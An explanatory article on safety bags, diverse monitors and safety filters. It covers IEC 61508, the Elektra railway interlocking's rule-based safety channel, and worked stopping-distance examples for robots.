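# The safety bag: a separate supervisor that vetoes unsafe actions in autonomous systems

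## What is a safety bag, and which failures is it meant to stop?

A safety bag is a separate component in a control system that checks each requested action before it takes effect and refuses any that break a safety rule. In a chemical dosing pump, for example, the main controller uses the demand, the temperature and a complicated control law to request a new flow every 10 milliseconds. A second, much smaller program controls a gate between the controller and the pump. It opens the gate for one cycle at a time, and only if the requested flow is at most 100 milligrams per second, has risen by no more than 10 milligrams per second in 10 milliseconds, and is consistent with the flow measured by a sensor. If a programming mistake makes the controller request 140 milligrams per second, the smaller program shuts the gate and switches the pump off without computing the right dose.

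The pump is a teaching example from *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a page by Risknowlogy, a firm that trains safety engineers. The idea is older. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (2004), Lussier, Chatila and colleagues at LAAS, a computing and robotics laboratory in Toulouse, wrote that a safety bag intercepts the actions that users or components of a system request and rejects those that would break its safety rules. They took the term from a 1991 paper on Elektra, an Austrian railway interlocking (the equipment that keeps signals and points from sending two trains onto the same track). Because the definition covers users as well as components, a safety bag should reject a dangerous command from an operator just as it would one from a faulty planning program.

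### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build safety-critical computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. In the definitions that Lussier and colleagues follow, a *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that can lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the actual or judged cause of the error. In the pump, the fault might be a wrong conversion factor that a programmer typed two years ago. It stays dormant until the controller runs that line and produces an error by storing 140 in memory instead of 14. The failure occurs when the pump delivers 140.

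The safety bag acts after an error occurs but before it causes a failure. It does not fix the fault, which stays in the program and may well produce the same error again.

A pump that the safety bag has switched off has still failed, because it no longer delivers the chemical, but this is a different kind of failure. *Reliability* means correct service without a break over some period, and *availability* means correct service at a given moment. *Safety* means the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. A *catastrophic failure* is one with such consequences, for example injuries to people. A safety bag protects safety but often reduces availability.

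That trade-off only makes sense if the system has a *safe state*, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. For a signal, the safe state is red, and for most robots it is standing still. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. If the dosing pump disinfects drinking water, leaving it off is harmless only for a while, and a safety bag cannot supply the missing dose because it can only refuse dangerous ones.

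Where the fault comes from matters as well. If a chip breaks, two identical computers that compare their outputs will notice, on the assumption that the same part does not break in both at once. Against a *design fault*, a mistake that people make while specifying, designing or programming the system, the second computer is no help, because it contains the same mistake. The Ariane 5 rocket gave the standard demonstration in 1996. A number grew too large for the software of the active guidance unit, which shut itself down, as its designers had intended. The backup had already shut down for exactly the same reason. The rocket lost its guidance data and broke up. (Shutting down was also no safe state for a rocket in flight.)

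### Two answers to a design fault

Since copying does not work, the redundant part has to differ from the original. Lussier and colleagues distinguish two things an engineer may want from this part, which lead to quite different designs.

One aim is to keep the service running, and the method for this is *diversity*, in which separate teams write several versions of a component from the same specification and a decision mechanism picks a result. The two best-known schemes both have entries in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems. Part 7 of the standard catalogues techniques, and its 2000 edition is publicly available in an Indian printing, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009).

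In *N-version programming*, which the catalogue lists as diverse programming, all N versions receive the same inputs and the system compares their outputs. The voting rule depends on whether the system has a safe state. If it does, the designers can require all versions to agree and send the system to the safe state when they don't. If not, they use a majority vote, and when there is no majority, they use fallbacks such as taking the middle value or freezing the output until the versions agree again.

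A *recovery block* runs the versions one after another. The first version computes a result, and an acceptance test checks it. If the result fails, the system undoes the side effects and tries the second version, and so on. According to the catalogue, the aim is to make it more likely that the program *eventually* performs its intended function.

The other aim is to limit the damage when a task goes wrong, whether or not the service continues. Lussier and colleagues put the safety bag in this category, along with "fail-fast" designs, which halt an erroneous task as early as possible so that its errors do not spread.

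A safety bag resembles the acceptance test in a recovery block, but it checks only whether an action would do harm, whereas an acceptance test checks whether a result is good enough to use. If a result fails the acceptance test, the recovery block tries another version. A safety bag has no better dose to substitute for one it rejects, and it will pass a dose that is harmless but useless.

The second difference is where the specification comes from. All N versions follow one specification, so if it omits a hazard, every version does too. According to the catalogue entry on diverse programming, the technique also does not avoid errors in interpreting the specification. It depends, too, on the disputed assumption that separately written programs fail on different inputs. A safety bag has its own specification, which starts from the harm to be prevented. It can therefore catch a mistake in the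 main controller's intended design, but only if someone anticipated the hazard and wrote a rule against it. But if a worker connects the dosing pump to the wrong tank, every request can still pass all the tests.

### Why the rules can be simpler than the task

The case for a safety bag is that it can be much smaller than the program it checks. Working out the right flow from demand and temperature may take a long program, but checking whether a flow is too high takes only one comparison.

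The difference is larger still in autonomous robots. Lussier and colleagues note that many of the decision problems these robots face are intractable in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time and memory. Designers therefore use rules of thumb, and sometimes give up the guarantee that the program's conclusions are true or that it will find the true ones. Such a planner can produce a bad plan even if its programmers made no mistakes. Checking one request against a fixed rule is much easier, as long as the rule refers to things the system can observe at that moment.

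A small safety bag is easier to check. CASS (2023), a set of templates for people who assess software against IEC 61508, explains that a short safety-related program leaves less room for mistakes and takes less effort to test thoroughly. Engineers can then use their most demanding methods on the safety bag and accept that the main controller will remain imperfect.

Even a small monitor can be wrong. The one in the Risknowlogy example is about sixty lines of C, and it has two problems. The plausibility test refuses any positive flow while the measured flow is zero, as it is when the pump is at rest, so the code as written would never let the pump start. The second problem is more serious. Nothing ties the open gate to the command that the monitor checked, so with unlucky timing the controller could send a new, unchecked command through a gate that opened for the previous one. The monitor would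 detect this on its next pass, but the pump would already have received the command. A reader can find both problems in a few minutes because the program is short, which is the argument for keeping monitors small. Risknowlogy lists the over-complex monitor, one that re-implements parts of the controller, among the common pitfalls.

A rule about the action also applies whatever the cause. A request for 140 is over the limit whether it came from a programmer's mistake, a corrupted memory cell or an operator's typing error. So although design faults are the main target, a safety bag can stop some failures that begin in hardware or with a user.

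### The technique in IEC 61508

Clause C.3.4 of the catalogue's 2000 edition is headed "Safety bag". In the text printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the aim is to protect against remaining specification and implementation faults in software that adversely affect safety. The safety bag is an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. It serves only to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". Its hardware and software should meet the appropriate *safety integrity level* (SIL), the standard's grade of rigour, which runs from 1 to 4.

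The safety bag has a somewhat wider job in the standard than in the LAAS definition, where it judges requests. In the standard, it monitors the main computer continuously, and if the system approaches a hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer must return it to a safe one. This addition makes sense for machines that can drift into danger without a new request, such as a vehicle rolling downhill. But it is odd to let the main computer handle the recovery, since the safety bag is there to guard against that computer's faults, and the entry makes no provision for the main computer failing to recover. The entry describes a recognised practice but gives no evidence that it works, such as a figure for how many faults it catches.

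The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) replaced the first. The technique is now called a "diverse monitor", for which Risknowlogy cites the old clause number, C.3.4. A diverse monitor may run on the same computer as the function it watches, with independence between the two, or on a separate computer. Risknowlogy recommends using the same computer where a second one is impractical, and describes a separate computer as giving stronger physical independence. CASS also lists monitoring "in the same computer" among the techniques that are particularly valuable at SIL 3 and 4, and expects a diverse monitor to cover the minimum safety requirements.

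Moving the monitor onto the controller's computer saves hardware, but the designers then have to show that the two are independent. Under the CASS templates, software that mixes safety functions with other functions all counts as safety-related unless the designers can show that the functions are adequately independent. If they can't, the large, complicated controller has to meet the same safety requirements as the small monitor, and the design loses its main saving. Part 3 of the standard (IEC, 2010) has an annex on techniques for keeping software elements on a single computer from interfering with each other.

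"Diverse monitor" is one of several names in use. LAAS-CNRS has moved from "safety bag" to "safety monitor", as in its *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, while *Independent Safety Systems for Autonomy* (2007) uses "safety monitoring systems". Control theorists such as Hsu and colleagues (2023) write of "safety filters", which may adjust an action instead of refusing it. "Doer/checker" is common among engineers of self-driving cars, and "runtime assurance" is common in aerospace, where it usually includes a simpler backup controller that takes over. *Supervisor* is a convenient general word for all of these, and a safety bag is the kind of supervisor that rejects requests against a fixed set of rules. Many monitors only raise an alarm, and a monitor that cannot block the action is not a safety bag.

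## How did the safety bag in the Elektra railway interlocking work?

An interlocking operates the *points*, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, and the signals that let a train proceed. It must also detect where the trains are, often with a track circuit, which sends a current through the two rails of a section. A train's axles short the current, so the detector at the other end stops receiving it and the section counts as occupied. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) explains that any other break in the current has the same effect, so a broken wire makes an empty section look occupied.

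To let a train through, the signaller requests a *route*, a path that starts at a signal. Before that signal may clear, the interlocking has to lock every set of points on the path in the right position, make sure the track is empty, and lock out every conflicting route. It may also have to turn points on a neighbouring track so that a runaway wagon cannot roll into the train's side. The locks stay on until the train has cleared the section or come to a safe stop.

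A single wrong command can defeat all this. If points move under a train, its front and rear may take different tracks, derailing it. If a signal clears for a path that another train is using, the two can collide. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, engineers at Thales' signalling company in Austria, name such a collision as the worst outcome of an incorrect output.

Railways traditionally guarded against this by using components with known ways of failing, arranged so that no failure could allow anything the working system would forbid. Ricci (1998), in *Safety, availability and capacity of electronic interlocking*, argues that this approach has limited use with microprocessors because they can fail in too many combinations. A manufacturer who moved the interlocking into software therefore needed another protection.

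### The logic channel and the safety channel

Klein described Elektra's version of that protection in a 1991 paper, from which the LAAS researchers took the term "safety bag". The system has two channels. The *logic channel* processes commands with a program in a procedural language, which spells out the steps the computer is to take. The *safety channel* checks those commands against rules written in a language called PAMELA. Elektra carries out a safety-critical command only if the safety channel approves, or "commits", it.

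The interlocking treats a missing approval as a refusal, so if the safety channel crashes or falls behind, the points stay where they are and the signal stays red.

The dosing pump's controller only had to find the right dose, and the monitor handled safety. In an interlocking, the main program must also keep trains apart, so a correct logic channel rejects a conflicting route without any help. The safety channel makes the same check by a different method. If it refuses a command, either one of the two programs contains a mistake or they are using different information about the track.

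### A route request, granted and refused

In the following example, the track layout and the conditions for each route come from Pachl's textbook. The exchange between the channels is invented to fit Klein's outline, and Elektra's rules may differ.

The layout is a small junction where a single line to C branches off a double line from A to B. It has five sets of points and twelve possible routes. Pachl's table has a row for each route, listing the positions its points must take ("normal" or "reverse") and the routes it locks out. Route 11-B1, from signal 11 straight along track 1 towards B, needs points 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the normal position and locks out seven other routes. Suppose points 3 and 4 are still reversed after an earlier train.

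1. The signaller requests route 11-B1.
2. The logic channel finds that none of the seven conflicting routes is in use and that points 3 and 4 have to move. It issues the command to move them.
3. The safety channel checks that no train is standing on those points and that no other route holds them. Both conditions are met, so it commits the command. The points move, and their new position is reported back.
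4. The logic channel locks the route and issues the command to clear signal 11.
5. The safety channel checks the signal command afresh. All four sets of points are locked in the normal position, the track is empty and no conflicting route is set. It commits, and the signal clears.
6. After the train has passed, the logic channel asks to release the locks. This command is dangerous as well, because a lock that opens too early allows points to move under the last carriages. The safety channel commits it only when the track circuits show that the train has gone.

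Now suppose that the train for route 11-B1 is still approaching signal 11, which is green, when the signaller requests route 12-A1. This route runs along the same track in the opposite direction and needs the same four sets of points in the same positions. No points would have to move, and the track is still empty. Pachl warns that when two conflicting routes need the same point positions, locking the points does not prevent both routes from being set, so the interlocking needs a separate function to prevent this.

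That function depends on the table's list of locked-out routes, which contains an error in the textbook. The row for 12-A1 lists "11-A1", a route that does not exist at this junction, instead of 11-B1. If a programmer copied the row as printed, the logic channel would check for a route that can never be set. Unless some other test rejected the unknown name, the logic channel would find no conflict and issue the command to clear signal 12. The two trains would then have green signals towards each other on one track.

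The safety channel would stop this if it had a rule that two routes may not be set in opposite directions over the same track. It would detect that route 11-B1 was set, withhold its approval and leave signal 12 at red, so the second train would wait.

Whether the safety channel catches the error depends on how its rule is written. A channel that looked up the same row of the same table would make the same error. But if its rule treated every conflict as mutual, it would catch the error even with the faulty table, because the row for 11-B1 correctly lists 12-A1.

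The rules in both channels depend on correct information about the track. If both channels receive a report that an occupied section is empty, both will approve the route. Pachl notes that heavy rust on the rails can keep a track circuit from detecting even ordinary trains, which is why railways typically require at least one train a day over a section with track circuits.

### Why the safety channel used rules

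The safety channel began as an experiment with 1980s artificial intelligence. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) specified a "safety module" to guarantee the safety of the whole system. They were building a complete prototype for Elektra, then a product of ITT-Austria, with about 100 to 200 safety assertions. Each assertion was a *production rule*, which consists of a condition and an action to take when the condition holds. The prototype used OPS83, an existing language for such rules.

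A program of this kind, called a *production system*, stores facts in its working memory. In an interlocking, the facts might be that section 7 is occupied, points 3 are normal or route 11-B1 is set. The program repeatedly finds all the rules whose conditions match the current facts, selects one and carries out its action, which may change the facts and cause other rules to match.

This form suits safety conditions well. "No points may move while their section is occupied" is already a rule, and it holds for every set of points at every station. The programmer can write it once and let the engine apply it to the current facts, whereas a procedural program needs the test at each place from which a command might come. An engineer who knows signalling but not programming can also compare such a rule with the railway's regulations. Because a list of conditions is structured differently from a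 sequence of steps, two teams are less likely to make the same mistake in both, though both still depend on the same regulations.

Each rule is easy to read alone, but the behaviour of the whole set depends on which rule the engine selects when several match, and on the facts that each action leaves behind. With 200 rules, nobody can see all of these interactions at a glance.

### What real time demanded of the rule engine

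Production systems had a reputation for being slow. Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988), in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, wrote that PAMELA ("pattern matching expert system language") was "born out of frustration" with existing tools, most of which could not handle time-critical problems efficiently. They worked at Alcatel Austria, Elektra's manufacturer, and mention that the company was using PAMELA for an expert system of hundreds of rules to monitor railway stations. This was very probably Elektra's safety channel or a closely related system.

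A production system spends most of its time matching rules against facts. Testing every rule against every fact in each cycle would take too long, so PAMELA, like OPS83, uses the Rete algorithm, which stores partial matches. When section 7 becomes occupied, the engine updates only the stored matches that involve that fact. An interlocking also has to delete facts constantly, because a moving train makes old ones false. When OPS83 deletes a fact, it repeats all the tests it ran when the fact arrived to find the matches it must discard. PAMELA stores counters and pointers with each partial match, so it can go to the affected entries without testing again.

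Besides being fast, the engine had to handle railway events that occur in the middle of a cycle. Suppose a new fact should cause twelve rules to match, and an interrupt deletes the fact when the engine has found only six of them. The engine would remove those six matches, then resume its work and add the other six, which depend on a fact that no longer exists. PAMELA prevents this by making every change to the working memory indivisible. Changes from interrupts wait in queues ordered by priority, and the engine processes them after each working-memory change, at the end of a rule's action, or at points that the programmer marks inside a long action.

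The language has a special type of rule for alarms, called a *demon*. An ordinary rule that matches has to wait to be selected, but a demon fires as soon as its condition holds, even if another rule is in the middle of its action. An interlocking can be slow to give an approval, because the train waits at red, but it has to act quickly when a wagon rolls into a route whose signal is already green.

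Demons make the program harder to reason about, because a fact that the interrupted rule was using may have changed or disappeared by the time the rule resumes. PAMELA has functions to test for this, but Barachini and Theuretzbacher rely on the programmer to call them wherever sensitive data is involved. Forgetting a call is the type of design fault that the safety channel is meant to catch in the other program.

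Their timings come from running standard puzzles on an IBM personal computer. In one, where a monkey has to reach some bananas, PAMELA was only about twice as fast as OPS83, but its lead grew as the engine had more partial matches to store. They concluded that Rete, with their changes, could meet the demands of many real-time applications. The measurements support only the weaker claim that PAMELA was fast for its day. A safety channel needs an upper limit on its worst-case response time, and a benchmark gives the time for only one case. Some of the gains also depended on the data. In an example about locomotives and carriages, one way of merging parts of the network saved time if 10% of the combinations passed a test but added time if 50% did.

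Barachini and Theuretzbacher expected further gains only from parallel machines. Two years later, *Execution of real-time expert systems on a multicomputer* (Bahr, Barachini and colleagues, 1990) described a research machine that ran a parallel version of the language.

### Three computers against breakdowns, two programs against mistakes

Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, distinguish two forms of redundancy in Elektra by their purpose. The two channels, which rely on design diversity, are meant to meet the safety requirements. For availability and reliability, the system relies on "actively triplicated redundancy", in which three computers do the same work at the same time, and on recovery while the system keeps running.

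*Fehlertolerantes Datenverarbeitungssystem* (fault-tolerant data processing system; Theuretzbacher, 1993), a patent that Alcatel Austria filed in 1987, shows how such a set of three computers can work. It gives railway interlockings as an example application, and its inventor had also worked on the OPS83 prototype. Elektra's hardware was probably similar. In the patented design, each computer sends the message it received to the other two, then accepts the version that at least two of the three agree on. Software in every computer does the voting, because a single voting device would bring down the whole system if it broke.

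The computers also have to vote on the order of messages. Suppose a train enters a section at almost the same moment as the signaller requests a route through it. A computer that receives the request first may grant it, while one that receives the report of the train first rejects it. Both are working correctly, but comparing only their results would make one look faulty. Theuretzbacher therefore added a second vote, which settles the order before any program receives the messages.

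The vote keeps trains running when a chip fails in one computer, but all three computers share any design fault in their program, so only the safety channel can block the resulting command. When the two channels disagree, there is no majority to show which is right, so the system can only withhold the command. Gerstinger and colleagues describe the same limit in a later Thales platform, where a disagreement between two computers reveals a failure but the pair cannot keep operating through it.

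Availability also affects safety. Ricci points out that when an interlocking is out of service, people take over its work, and their mistakes can turn a disruption into a hazard. A safety channel that often refused correct commands would delay trains and push staff into manual procedures that have fewer safeguards.

### Elektra in service

According to Kantz and Koza, development of Elektra began in 1985, the first system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. Ricci's list of early electronic interlockings includes two Alcatel installations in Austria, one at Neumarkt in 1989 with 34 sets of points and 37 signals, and one at Salzburg in 1996 with 156 sets of points and 238 signals. The list gives the manufacturer but not the product, though the 1989 date fits Elektra. Laun (2013), a PAMELA user in Vienna, wrote in the mailing-list post *Expert Systems and Functional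 programming* that the language had been in use since 1986 and had reached a "three-digit number of installations", all running around the clock. This informal remark is about the language, but it suggests that the rules stayed in use after expert systems went out of fashion.

None of these figures measures how well the safety bag worked. That would require knowing how often the safety channel refused commands that the logic channel had issued wrongly, and how often it refused correct ones. The abstract of Kantz and Koza's field report mentions experience with both design faults and physical faults but gives no numbers. Data for comparison were also scarce at the time. Ricci wrote in 1998 that too few electronic interlockings had been observed to establish their rate of faults and errors. Years of service without a collision would not show whether the safety channel had ever had to prevent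 one.

Elektra later became a Thales product. Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* lists it as LockTrac 6131 ELEKTRA, suitable for interlockings of any size and still with "two different software channels". It is rated SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level under the European railway standards. Hitachi's trade-show listing *RailPlex TM Distributed Control Architecture (DCA)* shows another LockTrac product under Hitachi's name, so Elektra has probably moved to Hitachi too.

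The SIL 4 rating does not show that the safety bag is the better design, because Thales gives the same rating to LockTrac 6111. Thales describes that system as three computers that decide by majority vote and does not mention a second, different program.

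## How does a supervisor decide whether an action is safe?

Elektra can simply refuse a dangerous command, because doing nothing is safe in an interlocking. Refusing a command may not keep a moving robot safe. If the supervisor refuses a request to speed up, the robot keeps rolling at its old speed, possibly towards a wall. The supervisor of such a machine has to judge an action by what the machine will still be able to do afterwards.

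### The decision loop

The supervisor sits between the main controller and the motors. In each cycle it intercepts the controller's request, reads the state of the machine and its surroundings from the sensors, and evaluates the safety rules. It can then *pass* the request on unchanged, *refuse* it and leave the current action running, *replace* it with another action, or *interrupt* the current action by starting a fallback such as full braking.

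```
repeat every cycle:
    state   = latest sensor readings
    request = new request, or else the action already running

    if state is missing or too old:
        apply(fallback)                       # interrupt
    else if safe(state, request):
        apply(request)                        # pass
    else if this design replaces actions and some action passes safe():
        apply(the passing action closest to request)   # replace
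    else if safe(state, action already running):
        keep it running, report the refusal   # refuse
    else:
        apply(fallback)                       # interrupt
```

Few supervisors have all of these branches, and a safety bag in the strict sense has no "replace" branch. But any supervisor of a moving machine has to run the loop even when no request arrives. For example, a robot may have permission to drive down an empty corridor at 1 metre per second when somebody steps out of a doorway. The supervisor therefore tests the running action again in every cycle, as if the controller had just requested it.

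### Why a harmless next state is not enough

The test `safe()` is the hard part, because checking that the predicted next state does no harm is not enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows why with the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

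Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and the controller asks to open the valve. A supervisor that looks one second ahead approves, because the level will then be 99 litres at most. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 101 and then 103 if nobody draws water. Closing the valve early would break the rule about wear, so the supervisor needed to refuse the request at 97 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues' supervisor refuses to open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6.

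An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a catastrophe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

The correct test needs some notation. Let *x* be the current state and *u* the requested action. Let *d* be a disturbance, meaning anything the designers cannot predict exactly, such as how much water people draw. The designers assume that *d* always lies within some set *D*. The next state is then f(x, u, d). The supervisor may pass *u* only if

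f(x, u, d) lies in Ω for every d in D.

Here Ω is the *safe set*, which must meet two conditions. First, it contains no failure state, such as an overflowing tank. Second, from each state in Ω, some fallback action leads to a state in Ω for every *d* in *D*. Once the system is in Ω, the fallback can therefore keep it out of failure for as long as necessary. Control theorists call a set that meets the second condition *controlled-invariant*.

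The state must include everything that limits later choices. In the tank, 97 litres belongs to Ω if the valve is closed, but not if the valve has just opened.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) distinguishes Ω from the *constraint set*, which contains every state that is not itself a failure. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it remains in the constraint set until it hits, but it has already left Ω.

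Many sets can meet the two conditions, and the choice determines how permissive the supervisor is. For a robot among fixed obstacles, the set of all positions where it stands still without touching anything is a valid Ω, but with this choice the robot could never move. The most permissive choice is the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which at least one policy could keep the system safe.

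### A worked example: a robot and a wall

A robot drives straight towards a wall. It takes 0.2 seconds from reading the state to braking, and the brakes then reduce its speed by 1 metre per second every second (1 m/s²). The fallback is full braking. At a speed of v metres per second, the robot covers v × 0.2 metres before the brakes act. It then needs v seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2 metres. The total is

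v × 0.2 + v²/2 metres.

The sensor reports the wall at 1.2 metres. If the main controller requests 1.0 m/s, the robot needs 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 metres to stop, so the supervisor passes the request. At 1.5 m/s it would need 0.30 + 1.125 = 1.425 metres, so the supervisor refuses. Setting the formula equal to 1.2 gives the highest speed the supervisor allows, about 1.36 m/s.

A supervisor that checked only the next state would allow 1.5 m/s, because after 0.2 seconds the robot would still be 0.9 metres from the wall. The check would pass again at 0.9 metres and at 0.6 metres. It would first fail at 0.3 metres, and by the time the brakes acted, the robot would have reached the wall at full speed.

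In the notation above, Ω is the set of states in which the wall is more than v²/2 metres away. The term v × 0.2 ensures that the robot is still in Ω when the brakes can next act. After approving a request, the supervisor cannot object until the next cycle, so the 0.2 seconds must cover not only the brake delay but the whole time from the reading behind one approval to the moment the brakes respond to the next refusal.

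*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this rule with KeYmaera, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs. The general version holds for any delay and braking power, and for robots that drive in curves. It becomes the formula above if the robot cannot accelerate between two checks.

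That is one of several simplifications in the example. If the robot were already moving at 1.0 m/s and could accelerate by 1 m/s² until the brakes acted, Mitsch and colleagues' formula would require 0.94 metres instead of 0.70. The example also treats the robot as a point, assumes perfect sensors, constant braking and a wall that does not move, and ignores anyone behind the robot who might run into it when it stops. For moving obstacles, the basic guarantee that Mitsch and colleagues prove is that the robot will have stopped before any contact, so a person could still walk into it.

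### What changes the margin

At 1.0 m/s, the supervisor acts when the wall is 0.70 metres away. Within 0.50 metres, a collision is unavoidable even if the brakes act at once. The 0.20-metre difference is the safety margin, and the delay uses up all of it. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Distance needed at 1.0 m/s | Highest speed with the obstacle at 1.2 m |
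|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 m | 1.36 m/s |
| Delay of 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s | 0.90 m | 1.20 m/s |
| Braking of 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² | 1.20 m | 1.00 m/s |
| Distance reading wrong by up to 0.1 m | 0.80 m | 1.30 m/s |
| Speed reading up to 0.1 m/s too low | 0.83 m | 1.26 m/s (as measured) |
| Person walking towards the robot at up to 1.0 m/s | 1.90 m | 0.65 m/s |

A delay adds stopping distance in proportion to speed, while weak brakes add it in proportion to the square of speed. At 2.0 m/s, doubling the delay adds 0.40 metres, but halving the braking power adds 2 metres.

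The table applies only if the designers know about each change and adjust the rule. Otherwise, the margin can become negative. Suppose they wrote the rule for braking at 1 m/s², but the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s². The supervisor still acts at 0.70 metres, but the collision became unavoidable at 1.00 metre. The robot hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s, even though the supervisor followed its rule exactly.

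Sensor errors need the same worst-case treatment. If the sensor reports a wall 1.2 metres away and may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the wall could be 1.1 metres away, and the rule has to hold at that distance. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a design for systems whose sensors are under attack, generalises this by allowing an action only if it is safe from every state consistent with the sensor data. This works as long as the designers have a true upper limit for the error, which is hard to obtain for learned perception.

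Factory robots that share a workspace with people follow a similar formula. The formula in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 adds up how far the person can move, how far the robot moves before it reacts, and how far it moves while stopping, plus allowances for a reaching arm and the uncertainty in both positions. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses a version that reduces to the formula in the worked example when the person's speed and all the allowances are zero.

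Such a formula must use the longest possible reaction time. If a supervisor usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200, the formula must use 200. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* makes this point about worst-case execution times but leaves out the stopping distance, because its system is meant to slow the robot early enough that it never has to stop. In the worked example, leaving out the stopping distance would remove 0.50 of the 0.70 metres. The shorter distance can be used to decide when the robot should slow down, but it cannot guarantee that the robot will stop in time.

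A proven formula can still be applied wrongly. In one table, Mitsch and colleagues list a safe distance of 0.61 metres for a robot moving at 1 m/s and an obstacle that may approach at the same speed. Their formula for moving obstacles gives 1.70 metres. The 0.61 figure matches their table for stationary obstacles, so the column seems to be a copying error.

### The common structure of safety filters

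Hsu and colleagues find the same three parts in a wide range of safety filters. The *fallback policy* gives an emergency action for every state, which in the worked example is full braking. The *monitor* tests the requested action, in this case with the stopping-distance rule. The *intervention scheme* determines which command reaches the motors, in this case by either passing the request through or braking.

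Two definitions connect the parts. The first requires that the monitor approve an action only if the system is not in a failure state now and the fallback can keep it safe from then on after the action, for every disturbance in *D*. The monitor may still reject safe actions, though this makes it less permissive. The second requires the intervention scheme to send the motors an action that passes the monitor whenever the fallback action would pass.

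From these definitions, Hsu and colleagues derive what they call the Universal Safety Filter Theorem. If the system starts in a state where the monitor approves the fallback, it will never enter a failure state, whatever the main controller requests. Each approval leaves the system in a state where the fallback still works, so in the next cycle the filter can either approve another action that preserves the fallback or use the fallback. The guarantee requires the fallback to remain available, even if it never runs.

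As worded, the theorem needs one more condition. An overcautious monitor could approve an action in one cycle and reject the fallback in the next, even though the fallback would work. The second definition applies only when the fallback passes, so the filter could then send any command to the motors, including a fatal one. Designers can prevent this by making the filter apply the fallback whenever a request fails, without testing the fallback first. The switching filters that Hsu and colleagues use as examples do this, as does the robot of Mitsch and colleagues, which may brake in any state without a test.

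The theorem also depends on the designers' assumptions about the world. Disturbances have to stay within *D*, and the supervisor's set of possible states has to include the true one. The proof covers only discrete time steps, so the designers have to check separately that the system stays safe between them. Hsu and colleagues tie each guarantee to an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system, and so reject the complaint that such guarantees promise "absolute safety". If the domain excludes wet floors, for example, the guarantee doesn't apply on them.

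The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will do anything useful. A filter that only allows the machine to stay stopped would satisfy it. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging into a moderately busy motorway and took the exit instead. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove progress separately, for instance that their robot can cross an intersection. They have to assume that the other vehicle never stops in the middle of the intersection, since no controller could get past an obstacle that blocks the way permanently.

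In principle, a perfect filter would override only actions that would take the system out of the maximal safe set. Engineers could then design the main controller for performance alone and lose nothing, because the filter would block only actions that no safe controller could take. Hsu and colleagues add that nobody can compute this filter for most robots of practical interest.

Three well-known families of methods fit this structure and differ mainly in how they obtain Ω. *Reachability analysis* works backwards from the failure states to compute the maximal safe set and the best fallback. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the standard method handles no more than about six. A *control barrier function* assigns each state a number that is positive inside a safe set, usually smaller than the maximal one, and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this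 number may fall, more strictly near the edge, and selects the permitted action closest to the one requested. This gives smooth control, but finding a valid function is often difficult. *Shielding*, the method used in the water-tank example, reduces the system to a finite number of states and treats it as a game between the supervisor and the environment. Ω is the set of states from which the supervisor can win whatever the environment does. The game for the tank has 602 states. If the real tank behaves in a way that the model excludes, this counts as a win for the supervisor, so the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model.

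A supervisor can also test each request by simulation, without a map of Ω. It predicts what would happen if the machine carried out the request and then switched to the fallback. It approves the request if the machine would reach a state the designers already know is safe, such as standing still, without failing on the way. Hsu and colleagues apply this to a robot in an unmapped building. The robot treats unseen space as occupied and rejects any action after which it could not brake to a stop within the space it has seen. This guarantees safety with a very simple fallback, provided that nothing else in the building moves.

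*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses a related argument. It requires that, at each step, some sequence of later actions ends in a safe set. For many robots, that sequence can simply be slowing down. A poor fallback makes the supervisor too conservative, because the simulation will often end outside the safe set and the supervisor will reject requests that a better fallback would have made safe.

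### Refusing an action or replacing it

After a refusal, the machine keeps acting while the main controller looks for a better action. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.3 m/s, 1.2 metres from the wall, when the controller requests 1.5 m/s. The supervisor refuses and the robot continues at 1.3 m/s, which is allowed because it needs 1.11 metres to stop. But 0.2 seconds later the wall is only 0.94 metres away. If the controller has not requested a lower speed by then, the supervisor has to interrupt. Refusal alone is therefore enough only if the current action can safely continue, as it can in an interlocking.

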